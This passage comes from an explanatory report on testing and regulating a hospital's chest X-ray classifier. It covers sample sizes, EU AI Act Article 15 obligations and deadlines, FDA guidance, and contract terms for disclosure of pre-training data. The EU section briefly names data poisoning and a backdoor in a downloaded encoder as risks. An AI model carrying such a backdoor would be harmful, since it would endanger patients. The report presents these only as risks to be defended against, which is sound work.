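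Five-fold cross-validation can get close to that number. The hospital divides its 5,000 X-rays into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every X-ray has been tested once. This takes little compute when the features are fixed. The margins are only approximate because the five classifiers share much of their training data. The hospital should also repeat the training from several random starts.

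Comparing models on the same cases also saves radiologists' time. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so radiologists only have to re-read the disagreements to learn which model is better. If the models disagree on 5% of 3,900 cases (q = 5%), that is 195 X-rays. The radiologists shouldn't know which model gave which answer.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many cases of a disease. If 5% of the 1,000 test X-rays show pneumonia, the hospital has only 50 cases from which to estimate the model's detection rate. At a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is ±11 percentage points. The hospital could add known pneumonia cases to the test set and report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

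### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers most deliberate attacks by requiring high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and adversarial examples. A backdoor in a downloaded encoder would fall under model poisoning. The article doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or prescribe a particular defence.

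These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. All of the Act's rules had been due to apply by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the wording of Article 15. When negotiators reached a provisional deal, MedTech Europe noted in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that medical AI remains, for now, under both the AI Act and the device regulations.

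The requirements could still become narrower before 2028. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equal protection. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

A medical AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Diagnostic software sold to hospitals usually needs such an assessment. Software that a hospital builds only for its own patients can be exempt from parts of the device rules, so it is less clear whether it counts as high-risk. The hospital should get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

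Under the grace period for older products, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model, provided the design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage improvements, because retraining an old product to resist attacks might count as a significant change and trigger all the new requirements at once.

### What US guidance requires

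The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends what a manufacturer should include in an application and how to design, deploy and maintain the device, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The FDA doesn't appear to have published the final version by late November.

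Even final FDA guidance isn't legally binding, though it shows how the agency interprets the law, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. The article also describes an exclusion for some software that supports clinical decisions. Software that analyses medical images, such as an X-ray model, doesn't qualify.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which deals more directly with hidden pre-training data but sets no requirements. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that many of these devices rely on another company's model, with little information about its training data. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds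 that manufacturers may have to monitor that model after the device goes on sale. The discussion paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output, so it may not apply to a simple classifier built on a contrastive encoder.

### What a developer must disclose about pre-training data

Neither the EU rules nor the US guidance requires a developer to tell a hospital the noise ratio of its pre-training data. From August 2028, the EU rules will require some related information if a hospital turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one. The hospital then becomes the new provider, and the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. Labelling a research model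 "not for clinical use" might be enough to exempt its provider.

A company that supplies a model as a component must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A small open-source image encoder could therefore come without such an agreement, although a hospital that has the weights can at least run its own tests.

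In the US, *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the discussion paper raises the idea of "foundation model device master files". A master file lets a supplier give confidential information directly to the FDA. The FDA might then learn about the training data while the hospital still could not. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

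Until the rules are clearer, the hospital can ask for more in its contract. The most useful item would be a hand-checked random sample of pre-training pairs. If reviewers found 50 mismatches among 1,000 pairs, the noise ratio would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 points. Such a sample can reveal common errors, but it would probably miss a few hundred poisoned pairs among millions. The hospital should also ask for the sources of the data, the filters applied, a list of public datasets used and notice of any change to the encoder.

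### From stored scans to daily use

The studies of RAN, CUFIT, RobustMedCLIP and adversarial training tested them on stored datasets, not in patient care. Practical details are scarce even for the models themselves. Mehmood and colleagues examined 13 representative studies of medical vision-language models. None reported how fast the model ran, and only four included an evaluation by human experts.

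A hospital can gather its own evidence through shadow deployment, one of the options in the FDA's discussion paper. The baseline and the defended model both read incoming scans, but doctors don't see the results. At 100 chest X-rays a day from different patients, the hospital would have the 3,900 cases it needs in about six weeks. During that time, it could also measure how fast the models run and count how many scans were too poor to read.
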